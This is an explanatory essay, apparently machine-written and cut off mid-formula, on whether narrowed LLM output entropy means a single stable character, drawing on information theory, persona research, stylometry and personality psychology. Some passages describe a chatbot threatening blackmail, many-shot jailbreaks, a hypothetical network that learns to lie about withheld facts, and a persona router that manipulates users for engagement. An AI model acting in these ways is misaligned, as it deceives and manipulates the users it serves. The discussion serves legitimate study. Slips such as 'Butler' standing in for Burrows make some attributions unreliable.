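# Low output entropy versus a single character in language models

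## Output distributions, entropy and characters in language models

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that companies train on very large amounts of text, first to predict how a text continues and then to answer people helpfully. Many users have noticed a side effect of the second round of training, which is that ten answers to the same question tend to resemble one another more than ten continuations from the same network would have before that round. Some readers conclude that the network has become one character with settled values. This conclusion combines a claim about how varied a model's outputs are with a claim about what sort of thing produces them, and both claims need definitions before anyone can check them.

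### From probabilities to text

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with the opening "So long and thanks for". The next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it drew "all", the new distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. Repeating these steps produces a sentence and eventually a page.

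A model's *output distribution* for a given text is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations. The probability of a continuation of several tokens is the product of each token's probability given everything before it.

Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten this distribution without touching the network, by means of a setting called *temperature*. The network first computes a raw score for each token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature τ divides every score before that step, so that a token with score u_i gets the probability

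p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

At τ = 1, the network's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and in the limit the same opening always yields the same text. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Jurafsky and Martin note that always choosing the most likely token produces generic and often repetitive prose. Sampling from the unmodified distribution has the opposite problem. Each rare token is improbable, but there are so many that they turn up often and spoil sentences. Most practical settings lie between these two.

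### Entropy

"Spread" needs a number. The usual one comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory. For outcomes with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the *entropy* is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 97 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.19 bits, most of which comes from the rare tails. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. For a fixed number of outcomes, it is highest when all are equally likely.

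The same formula applied to the next-token distribution gives the *token entropy*. The table shows how temperature alone changes it in the four-token example.

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.00 |

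Comparing the entropy of two models means little unless the experimenter sampled both at the same temperature. Each entropy value also describes only one distribution, the one the model produces for a given text. A single figure for a whole model is therefore an average over whatever prompts the experimenter chose.

Prompts matter because they change the model's output distribution. Supplying information through a prompt, without changing the network, is called *conditioning*. Shannon proved that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average, unless the two are independent, in which case the uncertainty stays the same. A particular prompt can still increase uncertainty about what comes next. For example, "The capital of France is" has few sensible continuations, but adding "a city where" allows many more.

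### Wording and answer

Shannon was designing for telephone and telegraph lines, and he considered meaning irrelevant to that engineering problem. Meaning matters for language models, since two sentences can differ in every token and give the same answer. Token-level measures mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it, as described in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024).

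*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) shows the size of the difference with a small example. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats. But the first two wordings give the same answer, so the answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over answers is 0.33 nats. If the second wording had been "Rome", all three answers would be different and both entropies would be 0.94 nats. The entropy over answers is the *answer-level entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues call semantic entropy.

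Kuhn and colleagues measure entropy over meanings by sampling several answers to a question, often fewer than twenty, and grouping those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which the researchers test with a smaller language model. They then add up the probabilities within each group and apply the entropy formula to the totals. When they checked the grouping by labelling 300 outputs by hand, it was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 95% on another.

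Grouping outputs by answer either lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. A model that gives nearly all its probability to one exact wording also gives nearly all of it to one answer, but a model that nearly always gives the same answer may word it in many ways. For factual questions, it is fairly clear what counts as the same answer. For a story topic, a choice between two jobs or an opinion on a tax, the experimenter has to decide how coarse the groups should be, and coarser groups give lower or equal entropy.

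### From base model to chat model

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The network predicts each token in text from the web and books, using the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the correct token more probable. The result is a *base model*, a network trained only to predict text.

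Base models are poor at following instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, an early GPT model continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable guess at how a document containing the first request might continue, but it doesn't help the person asking.

*Post-training* is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. The first is instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning in which the network still predicts tokens, now on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, and learns only from the responses. The second is *preference training*, which the textbook calls preference alignment. Each example has a prompt and two candidate answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. In one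 of the textbook's examples, a parent wants the assistant to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter who is home alone. In the chosen answer the assistant declines and suggests a babysitter, and in the rejected one it asks for her name. Training raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does this with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The third stage rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

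All of these stages change the model's weights, while a prompt leaves them unchanged and its effect ends with the conversation. Since post-training and prompting can produce similar-looking answers, it is useful to check how much of any observed behaviour comes from the prompt.

### Characters and the Assistant

Base models learn from text by very many writers about even more people, real and invented. Predicting that text well requires some grasp of what each of them would say or do next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the opening, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job that he has secretly been pursuing himself. In the model's continuation, David faces a dilemma and writes a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the network has to keep track of what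 Linda knows, what David wants and what sort of man he is.

A *character*, also called a persona, is a pattern of traits, beliefs and values that a text expresses and that predicts what the speaker would do next. This definition does not specify what in the network produces the pattern, and it applies to David as much as to a chatbot.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model in conversation as maintaining a distribution over characters consistent with the text so far, which each new line narrows. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user tells the model to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the model need not, because it can generate each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user asks for the object and then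 regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. (The paper notes that a model that writes its choice down in hidden notes would behave like the human.) On this account, the model also need not settle on one character at the start of a conversation, and a regenerated reply may come from a different character that fits the earlier text.

Shannon described a simpler model of the same kind, which he called a mixed source. It consists of several sources of text, each with its own statistics, one of which is picked at random at the start and then runs indefinitely. In his example, there are two sources, picked with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. A single run of a mixed source could look exactly like one from the improvising player of Shanahan and colleagues. The difference appears when someone goes back to the middle of the run and samples again, because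 only the mixed source has already made its pick.

A developer can make even a base model play a helpful assistant by laying out the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, perhaps with some sample exchanges first (one early prompt had fourteen). The most likely continuation is then a helpful reply. Post-training makes this role, called *the Assistant*, the character in which a chat model answers by default. Some developers write a description of the character they are aiming for. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic also uses it in training.

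Marks and colleagues insist on distinguishing the Assistant from the network that generates it, as one would distinguish a character in a novel from the novelist. They think it is sensible to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals, but much riskier to speak of the network's. They accept the first because understanding the Assistant's psychology helps predict what it will do in untested situations. They leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does, or whether something else in the network also influences its behaviour.

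### The two claims

The *narrowing claim* is that post-training has reduced the spread of a model's outputs. The *single-character claim* is that the network is now one character, whose values stay the same across contexts.

Narrowing is often called mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short web essay, claims that models lose much of their variety through preference training and similar methods, and that raising the temperature does not bring it back. Taken literally, the claim about temperature is wrong, because by the formula above a high enough temperature flattens any distribution. But this makes nonsense more likely along with the sensible alternatives, so in practice raising the temperature may well fail to restore useful variety. How far outputs narrow, and at which stage of training, are empirical questions.

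In a post about ChatGPT on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a blunt version of the single-character claim, writing, "Now it only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant" (HHH stands for helpful, harmless and honest). Alexander still describes the network as a simulator that plays the character. The single-character claim is stronger, since it holds that the network is the character and that the character's values are stable.

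The claim that a model has "stable values" can be tested only if it rules something out. For example, a model might put candour above comfort when a user asks what to tell a friend about a weak business plan. If that reflects a stable value, the model should show the same priority when a tester rewords the question or reorders the options, and on other topics, such as a bad medical result or a dull manuscript. It should still do so at the end of a long conversation, even if the user has been pushing for flattery throughout.

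A model's character is harder to test when the model is playing a role. A model writing a flatterer's lines in a comedy will produce flattery, as any competent playwright would, so a tester learns little from it. The decisions that a role leaves open are more informative. For example, a tester can check whether a model playing a salesman, a doctor or a historical figure still puts candour first when it advises a user who has a real choice to make.

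Finally, the character should resist replacement, whether by a prompt or by further training. A familiar example of replacement dates from February 2023, when Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. Companies aim for a friendly and polite persona, but users reported that the chatbot threatened one person with blackmail and declared its love for another. Resistance comes in degrees, because enough training will change any network. A tester can only measure how much prompting or training it takes to change a priority, and compare that with the amount needed to change something that isn't a value, such as a favourite phrase.

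## The argument from narrow output to a single character

Seeing a chat model give ten similar answers does not test whether its priorities survive rewording, role-play or further training. Readers nonetheless worked out an argument that goes directly from similar answers to a single character, in the comments on *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher then at the AI company Conjecture who writes as janus.

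The post compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. After writing a lot of fiction with base models, janus had come to see them as simulators. A prompt leaves most of a story's world unspecified, so each new sample from a base model fills in a different past as well as a different future. On many prompts, the tuned model instead wrote nearly the same text every time, and it often came back to the same ending after janus had rewritten a sentence in the middle. janus wrote that on such prompts its behaviour "resembles that of a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but added that the significance of this was unclear.

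One reader suggested an explanation. Think of a base model as a mixture of speakers, each with some goal for the conversation. The model in effect draws a goal g and then draws words that suit it, so that

P(text) = Σ_g P(g) P(text | g)

If raters give each answer a single score for quality, training moves probability towards the few goals that score well, and the answers become more alike. The resulting mix of goals has the same form as Shannon's mixed source.

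Another reader took the idea further, arguing that predicting internet text well means inferring which of very many possible authors wrote a passage. Preference training presents only one author, so after enough of it the model is no longer uncertain about who is speaking. It is as if every sample began with a fixed code naming that agent. The reader concluded, "The mask becomes the face." The model should still be uncertain about events the agent only reports, such as a coin flip.

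### The argument in steps

Put in order, and extended to the conclusion that some readers now draw from it, the argument runs as follows.

1. A base model's outputs vary for two reasons: the text leaves open who is speaking, and any one speaker could say different things.
2. Post-training rewards the answers of one kind of speaker.
3. It therefore removes most of the uncertainty about who is speaking.
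4. Removing that uncertainty makes outputs less varied, which is what users observe.
5. Nothing else explains the narrowing as well, so the network has settled on one speaker.
6. Since the network now trains on only one speaker, it loses the ability to produce others and becomes that speaker everywhere.
7. The speaker's values are therefore the network's values, and they hold across contexts.

The first four steps are plausible, although the second needs a correction. In the comment, the single agent is the reward model used in RLHF. Several sources later told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had described its method only as similar but slightly different, using the same human feedback data. Models trained with RLHF behaved similarly, so the narrowing was real, but more than one training method can produce it.

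Step 5 depends on how well other explanations account for the narrow output. Steps 6 and 7 go far beyond what repeated samples from one prompt could establish. The comment itself stops short of step 7, since it says the agent will keep its beliefs only until the prompt gives it reason to think otherwise.

The image of a fixed code also fits a very different situation, in which someone puts the same hidden header before every text that a base model receives. If the header introduces a polite clerk who answers questions, the answers become more alike, and the same clerk seems to speak each time. Deleting the header brings back every other speaker, but a user who cannot see it might well conclude that the network has turned into the clerk. Reaching step 6 therefore requires a reason to think that the code cannot be removed.

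The comment does offer a reason, which is forgetting. A network trained on a single task may learn that task in place of the general skill of working out which task it faces. According to the comment, though, this happens only if the network trains for long enough and the penalty for drifting from the base model's distribution, which RLHF normally includes, is weak. Whether a given chat model has forgotten its other speakers therefore depends on its training, and a tester can investigate by trying to bring them back.

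### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues accept something close to the first three steps and stop well before the sixth. In their persona selection model, pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training examples then serve as evidence. When an example pairs an input x with an answer y, the hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and those that predict otherwise lose it. This produces a new distribution over Assistant personas, which the prompt can shift again. Marks and colleagues state that their model does not make the Assistant a single, coherent persona across contexts.

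A toy calculation shows how this differs from the model becoming the character it plays. Four characters are equally likely at the start, and the first is twice as likely as any of the others to give each training answer. By Bayes' rule, each answer doubles the first character's odds against each of the others. After ten answers those odds are 1,024 to 1, and the entropy over characters has fallen from 2 bits to about 0.03. The first character now has a probability of 0.997, so almost every sample will come from it.

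Now a user writes a prompt containing ten sample answers, each twice as likely to come from the second character as from any other. These make the first two characters equally likely, and another ten make the second 1,024 times as likely as the first. A real network may not add up evidence this neatly, but Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks the same way. These prompts show the Assistant complying with many harmful requests, until the examples outweigh what the network learned in training about refusing them.

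Other behaviour suggests that a chat model can still produce text that does not come from the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. The model continued with the file data of a programming notebook, as if the request were a line in that file, much as a base model might. Even within a chat, an AI assistant made to repeat one word many times may eventually produce text resembling its pretraining data. Marks and colleagues also point to internal features that the Assistant shares with people and fictional characters in the training text.

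However, the strict view that post-training acts only as a permanent prompt, conditioning the original distribution and doing nothing else, seems to them too strong for the evidence. Some of the Assistant's traits evidently spread to text in which the Assistant is not speaking. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside any chat, it changed the subject every time. In a coin-flip experiment, the network's output favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, even when it was writing the user's words.

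The network itself may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's, which is close to what the commenter had in mind. Or training may have made certain traits more common in every character the network produces, which Marks and colleagues call persona leakage. They don't think the evidence is enough to choose between these explanations. The answer may also change as post-training grows. A commenter on their post expects heavy reinforcement learning to break down the distinction between the Assistant and the network. Marks and colleagues share some of this worry about longer and more intensive post-training, but in their experience the persona selection model did not become a worse predictor during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal.

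### Splitting the entropy

Step 5 treats a fall in the variety of outputs as a fall in uncertainty about the speaker. Information theory shows exactly what this leaves out. Fix a prompt, and let Y be the output and C the character that produces it. Then

H(Y) = H(Y|C) + I(Y;C)

The term H(Y|C) is the average entropy of the output for someone who already knows which character is speaking. The other term, I(Y;C), is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which reading the output reduces uncertainty about the character. The variety an experimenter sees is the sum of the two.

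Suppose a base model has four equally likely characters, and each has eight equally likely openings that no other character uses. There are 32 equally likely openings, so H(Y) is 5 bits. Once the character is known, eight openings are left, so 3 bits of entropy remain. The other 2 bits are information about the character, because each opening is used by only one.

| Situation | H(Y\|C) | I(Y;C) | H(Y) |
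|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, four characters with eight openings each | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Training selects one character and leaves its eight openings | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Training keeps all four characters and leaves each two openings | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A prompt makes the untouched base model play one character | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An experimenter who measures only the spread of openings sees it fall from 5 bits to 3 in each of the last three rows. In the third row, the network has as many characters as before, but each has a smaller repertoire. In the fourth row, the fall occurs without any training.

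*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also treats the character as a variable with its own entropy. It uses lists of 8, 12 and 23 personas, including a hopeless romantic and a pedant, and gives their entropies as 3.0, 3.58 and 4.52 bits, the values for equally likely personas. Researchers who write such a list know the possible values of C. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary chat model, and the total entropy alone is not enough to work out the size of its two parts. Researchers have to identify the character from other evidence, such as its choices in new situations or the network's internal activity.

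The example also made identification easier than usual, because no two characters shared an opening. If all four began with "Hello", the output entropy would be zero, but the entropy over characters would still be 2 bits. Getting the same answer every time helps identify the character only if the possible characters would answer that question differently. A saint and a swindler both answer 56 when asked for seven times eight. Moral questions can also fail to separate characters, since a swindler who wants a client's trust will give the same advice as an honest broker until there is money to take.

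### Prompts, temperature and switches

The calculations above each concern one prompt, while the single-character claim covers all prompts. Suppose a model receives two equally common prompts, gives one fixed answer to each, and speaks as a different character in each answer. Given the prompt, the output and the character both have zero entropy, but across the two prompts the character has 1 bit of entropy. Averaging the per-prompt output entropy over thousands of prompts would not reveal this, because the average of many zeros is zero. The choice of prompts also affects whether output entropy is low at all. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the low entropy of post-trained models depends on context, mainly on the Assistant's role and on text the model wrote itself.

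A simpler counterexample is sampling at temperature zero, where every model has zero sampling entropy, including base models. A base model at this setting still continues a sermon as a preacher and a ransom note as a kidnapper, so it is not a single character. Comparing models at temperature 1 avoids this problem, but a model can still put nearly all its probability on one continuation of each prompt while the continuations of different prompts belong to different characters.

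A model could also switch characters by a fixed rule, so that the switch is invisible from outside. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can produce Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to produce a version of Alice who knows the results and lies. It could also learn to speak as Bob whenever the Olympics come up and as Alice otherwise. In that case no character lies, because Bob doesn't know the results.

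Both networks would give the same answers with the same confidence, and a user would see one well-informed assistant with a gap in its knowledge. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the assistant is honest. A tester could not tell the networks apart by sampling the same answer more times, but could try asking about the Olympics and requiring, in the same reply, an account of something else that happened in 2023. A lying Alice could give this account, but Bob could not. If the rule switched back to Alice between sentences, this test would also fail, and the tester would have to look inside the network.

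The switching rule in the Olympics case hides a fact, but Marks and colleagues also consider one that serves a goal. They use the term "router" for a mechanism that selects which persona to produce, and they describe one that results from training an assistant to keep users engaged. It switches personas until one holds the user's interest, and none of the personas needs to want engagement. Such a system would have a stable aim across conversations but a changing character, so even showing that a model has consistent goals would leave open whether those goals belong to a single character.

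The inference also fails in the other direction. High output entropy doesn't refute the single-character claim, because one steady character can produce very varied text. A single character with 32 equally likely openings has the same output entropy, 5 bits, as the four characters in the table. A person of firm principles can tell a different bedtime story every night. An honest character who reports the rolls of a fair die should produce about 2.58 bits of entropy per roll, and lower entropy would make its reports less honest.

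### The best case for a link

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives a better argument for connecting narrowness with agency than the one in the comments. An agent that pursues a goal over many steps has to be able to rely on its own later steps. For example, a writer with no idea what the next paragraph will contain cannot build towards a conclusion. A model that predicts arbitrary documents must instead preserve all the uncertainty that natural text contains. Li and colleagues infer that making a model better at acting will tend to narrow it, and that an agent working towards a long-term goal may no longer represent the full range of possible agents and goals.

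Li and colleagues' experiments on the Llama 2 and OLMo model families fit this picture. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. One RLHF model answered a hundred times a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript, and most of the answers contained the same long passages in the same order. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and compare them to an outline that the model fills in. Low diversity doesn't fully account for the predictability. When they adjusted the sampling of one RLHF model until its text was about as diverse as its base model's, it still predicted its own text more confidently than the base model predicted its own.

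One of their results bears directly on step 6. RLHF models were worse than their base models at predicting ordinary documents, even after Li and colleagues trained both on those documents. Post-training had changed the weights in a way that was at least not trivial to reverse. If it had only added a removable code, we might expect a little retraining to remove it. Li and colleagues do not conclude, however, that the RLHF models had lost the ability to predict such documents.

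The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the single-character claim because it infers predictability from agency. Step 5 needs the converse inference, which fails because some predictable things, such as clocks, are not agents.

To write a coherent answer, a writer must be able to predict the rest of that answer, but different answers to the same question need not resemble each other. For example, a planner could pick one of eight outlines at random and then follow it exactly. Its answers would have 3 bits of entropy, all from the choice of outline, and everything after that choice would be perfectly predictable. The need to plan therefore explains why a model is confident in the middle of an answer much better than it explains why a hundred answers follow the same outline.

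On text that people had written, the RLHF models in this study spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, so their confidence does not extend to everything they read. A defender of the single-character claim could reasonably reply that an agent should be sure of its own next move and unsure of a stranger's. But accepting this reply means giving up the idea that the network has only one speaker left to predict. The reply also leaves open what values the agent has, since an outline for comparing two programming languages would suit a flatterer and a blunt critic equally well.

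### How much narrowing should change one's mind

None of these objections makes narrowing irrelevant. If a network really had become one character, its outputs would probably be less varied than those of a network that could be anyone. How much the observation should count depends on how strongly other explanations predict it. With S for the single-character claim and N for the observed narrowing, Bayes' rule gives

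P(S|N) / P(not S|N) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(N|S) / P(N|not S)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone initially gives the single-character claim a 20% probability and thinks narrowing would be 95% likely if the claim were true. If they think narrowing would be only 10% likely if the claim were false, observing it should raise their probability to about 70%. If they think it would be 90% likely even then, their probability should rise only to about 21%.

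The second set of numbers is closer to the truth, because rewarding some answers over others is enough to predict narrowing, without assuming a character. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that training on high-reward examples left the first token of a model's answer with much lower entropy than training on low-reward ones. A program rewarded for naming chess moves would narrow in the same way, and nobody would take that as evidence of a personality.

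Some of the narrowing fits the single-character claim badly. When asked for random numbers, the tuned model that janus studied strongly favoured certain ones, even when the prompt said that the number came from a fair die. One commenter objected that it is hard to name a conversational goal for which 97 is the best random number. A character who reports dice rolls carelessly or dishonestly could explain this, but a simpler explanation would be that training reinforced answers that the model already slightly favoured or that raters happened to approve.

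Other forms of narrowing would be stronger evidence of a single character. If every answer opens with the same cheerful phrase, a reward for cheerful phrases is enough to explain it. It would be harder to explain away a model that made the same choice between candour and comfort across hundreds of unrelated situations, in the voices of several different speakers, when training examples had not covered most of those situations. The short essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes an intermediate case, claiming that narrowed models become worse at simulating diverse populations, such as the respondents in a social science study. If a model could no longer produce a convincing range of opinions even with a detailed description of each respondent, it would have lost speakers it could once simulate, as well as variety in phrasing. If detailed descriptions restored the range, that would show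 the model could still simulate those speakers.

### Where the predictions differ

The narrowing claim predicts lower entropy after post-training. It is compatible with almost any result in the tests below, while the single-character claim is compatible with fewer. The middle column therefore describes what a tester could expect if post-training had narrowed the outputs but left the network able to produce many characters.

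| What the tester does | Narrower outputs, many characters | One character with stable values |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model write the user's lines, or continue a stranger's text | Variety returns, and choices follow whoever is speaking | The Assistant's priorities appear wherever the text leaves a choice open |
| Rewords a question or reorders the options | The answer may flip, with high confidence both times | The same priority decides each version |
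| Moves to topics that training did not cover | Habits from one topic predict little about another | Choices on familiar topics predict choices on new ones |
| Assigns a role and leaves some decisions open | The role settles the open decisions | The Assistant's values settle them |
| Fills the prompt with examples of contrary behaviour | Values give way about as easily as habits of style | Values hold out much longer than habits of style |
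| Examines the network's internal activity | The Assistant is one of many characters that the network can still represent and produce | The Assistant's preferences guide choices whoever is speaking |
| Trains the model further on a different character | A small amount of training brings in the new character | Values resist training that easily changes a favourite phrase |

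## Habitual style and stable character in human writers

Research on human writers can help test whether narrow output implies a single character, because people's habits of style and the consistency of their behaviour have been measured separately. A writer can keep the same verbal habits while writing as different people, and a person with a stable character can behave very differently from one hour to the next.

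### Identifying authors by their habits

*Stylometry* is the practice of identifying authors by counting features of their writing. The underlying theory, as Juola (2013) explains in *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, is that language requires constant small choices and people make many of them by habit. For example, a writer can say that a salad fork is "to the left of" the plate, "on" its left or "at" its left. Dialect and social pressure don't seem to explain which phrase a writer uses, but individual writers tend to keep using the same one.

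Short, common words are especially useful for telling writers apart, because they appear in texts on any subject. In the 1960s Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay had published under the shared name Publius. Hamilton never wrote "whilst" and Madison never wrote "while". Madison also used "by" twice as often as Hamilton. Word counts could distinguish the two men even though they wrote under the same name and argued the same case.

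Such words occur too often for anyone to study them one at a time, which is why, as Burrows notes in *Textual Analysis*, the work needs statistics. The analyst turns each text into a list of frequencies and calculates how far apart the lists are. One common measure is the cosine distance, which for lists a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² · √Σ b_i²)

The distance is 0 when the two lists have the same proportions. Suppose an anonymous text contains "by" 12 times and "upon" 3 times per thousand words. Its distance is about 0.001 from an author who uses "by" 10 times and "upon" twice, and about 0.14 from an author who uses each word 6 times. Real analyses compare many more features.

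### Rowling as Galbraith

In 2013 an anonymous Twitter user told the Sunday Times that Robert Galbraith, supposedly a first-time novelist, was J. K. Rowling. A reporter asked Patrick Juola, who develops author-identification software at Duquesne University, to examine Galbraith's detective novel *The Cuckoo's Calling*. Juola compared it with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and with one novel each by Val McDermid, P. D. James and Ruth Rendell. He divided the Galbraith novel into 11 sections of about a thousand lines and calculated which of the four other novels was closest to each section.

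He did this with four measures: the distribution of word lengths and the frequencies of the 100 most common words, of word pairs, and of four-character sequences, such as the "nsid" in "inside". The table gives the number of sections closest to each author.

| Measure | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 (all James) |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
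| Four-character sequences | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Word pairs | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling won half of the 44 comparisons, and she was the only candidate who came first or second on every measure. Juola estimated that a randomly chosen author would do that well about one time in sixteen, given an even chance of placing in the top two of four on each measure. He admitted that this treats the measures as independent, which is not quite true because common words also appear in the word pairs and character sequences.

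The habits were therefore still detectable after the supposed author's name, sex and publishing history had all changed, though they were less distinct than the word "fingerprint" suggests. They also don't reveal what Galbraith cares about, since a kind writer and a cruel one may both write that the fork is "to the left of" the plate. Rowling presumably didn't take on new values along with the pen name, so the case shows only that a style can survive a change of apparent author. Examples of the same habits in speakers with opposed characters have to come from fiction.

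### Austen's speakers

John Burrows, a literary scholar in Australia, studied the dialogue of Jane Austen's characters in *Computation into Criticism* (1987). He observed that the 20 to 50 most common words, such as "the", "of", "we" and "was", make up between a third and a half of an Austen novel. Critics had mostly ignored these words. Burrows counted the 30 most common ones in the speeches of 47 major characters, nearly all of whom speak more than 2,000 words. He then compared the characters using chi-squared tests, which estimate whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, and correlations between their word frequencies.

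Austen's characters differ widely in how often they use some common words. Admiral Croft, the sociable sailor of *Persuasion*, uses "we", "us" and "our" 24.58 times per thousand words, more than anyone else in Austen. The self-centred Lady Catherine de Bourgh of *Pride and Prejudice* uses them least, at 2.13 times per thousand. In the same novel, the wayward Lydia Bennet, who mostly tells stories about herself, says "was" at eight times the rate of the pompous clergyman Mr Collins. Collins, who keeps talking about his patroness Lady Catherine, says "her" at almost eight times Lydia's rate.

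One author can therefore create speakers whose habits differ even in words that readers hardly notice. But Burrows also found that every author he studied kept a recognisable style across all of their characters. The talkative Miss Bates and the ironic Henry Tilney sound different, yet they share speech patterns that would be out of place in a novel by Henry James or E. M. Forster. Butler concluded that a novel's dialogue could serve as a test of who wrote it. So Lydia and Collins, who would agree about very little, share some habits of speech.

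Authors also differ in how distinct they make their characters' speech. Austen's characters differ from one another more than Forster's do, and much more than James's. The six speakers in Virginia Woolf's *The Waves* resemble one another and the narration even more closely, though they are still six characters with different lives. Measuring only how much speakers differ in their use of common words would show much less variety in Woolf than in Austen, but that would not mean *The Waves* has fewer than six characters.

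Butler suspected that 30 grammatical words might not represent the language of a novel as a whole, and she pointed out that novelists often make their characters more distinct than real people are. The second point limits what Austen's novels can show about people in general. Better evidence about them comes from psychology.

### One person on many occasions

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that people rank about the same on a trait such as honesty or talkativeness from one situation to another, so that the most talkative person at a party would also be among the most talkative in a seminar. He reviewed studies that correlated people's behaviour across situations, including Hartshorne and May's work on deceit among schoolchildren in the 1920s. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports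 that Mischel consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.4 means that someone in the top half in one situation has a 63% chance of being in the top half in another, compared with 50% if the scores were uncorrelated. Mischel later recalled that his conclusions upset the field because they implied that researchers "had been looking in the wrong places".

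William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, approached the problem through experience sampling, in which people report on their ordinary behaviour many times over. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001) reports three studies in which people described what they had just been doing, several times a day for two to three weeks. *An Intraindividual Process Approach to the Relationship Between Extraversion and Positive Affect* (Fleeson, Malanos and Achille, 2002) describes in detail one study, parts of which had appeared in the 2001 paper. Forty-six students carried handheld computers for 13 days. Every three hours from noon to midnight, they rated from 1 to 7 how talkative, energetic, assertive and adventurous they had been during the previous hour. The average of the four ratings was the extraversion score for that hour. Four students gave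 too few valid reports, and the other 42 completed an average of about 51 of the 65 possible reports.

The students' average extraversion ranged from 2.47 to 5.35. Each student's scores varied around their own average, with standard deviations between 0.65 and 1.80, and most students regularly went from very introverted to very extraverted. The 2001 studies found the same for agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. A typical person's scores varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages differed from one another. Yet a person's average in one week strongly predicted their average in another, with correlations of around 0.9.

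These two findings seem to conflict, but averaging reconciles them. Let ρ be the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. If the deviations on separate occasions are independent, two single occasions from the same person correlate at ρ, and averages over k occasions correlate at

r = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

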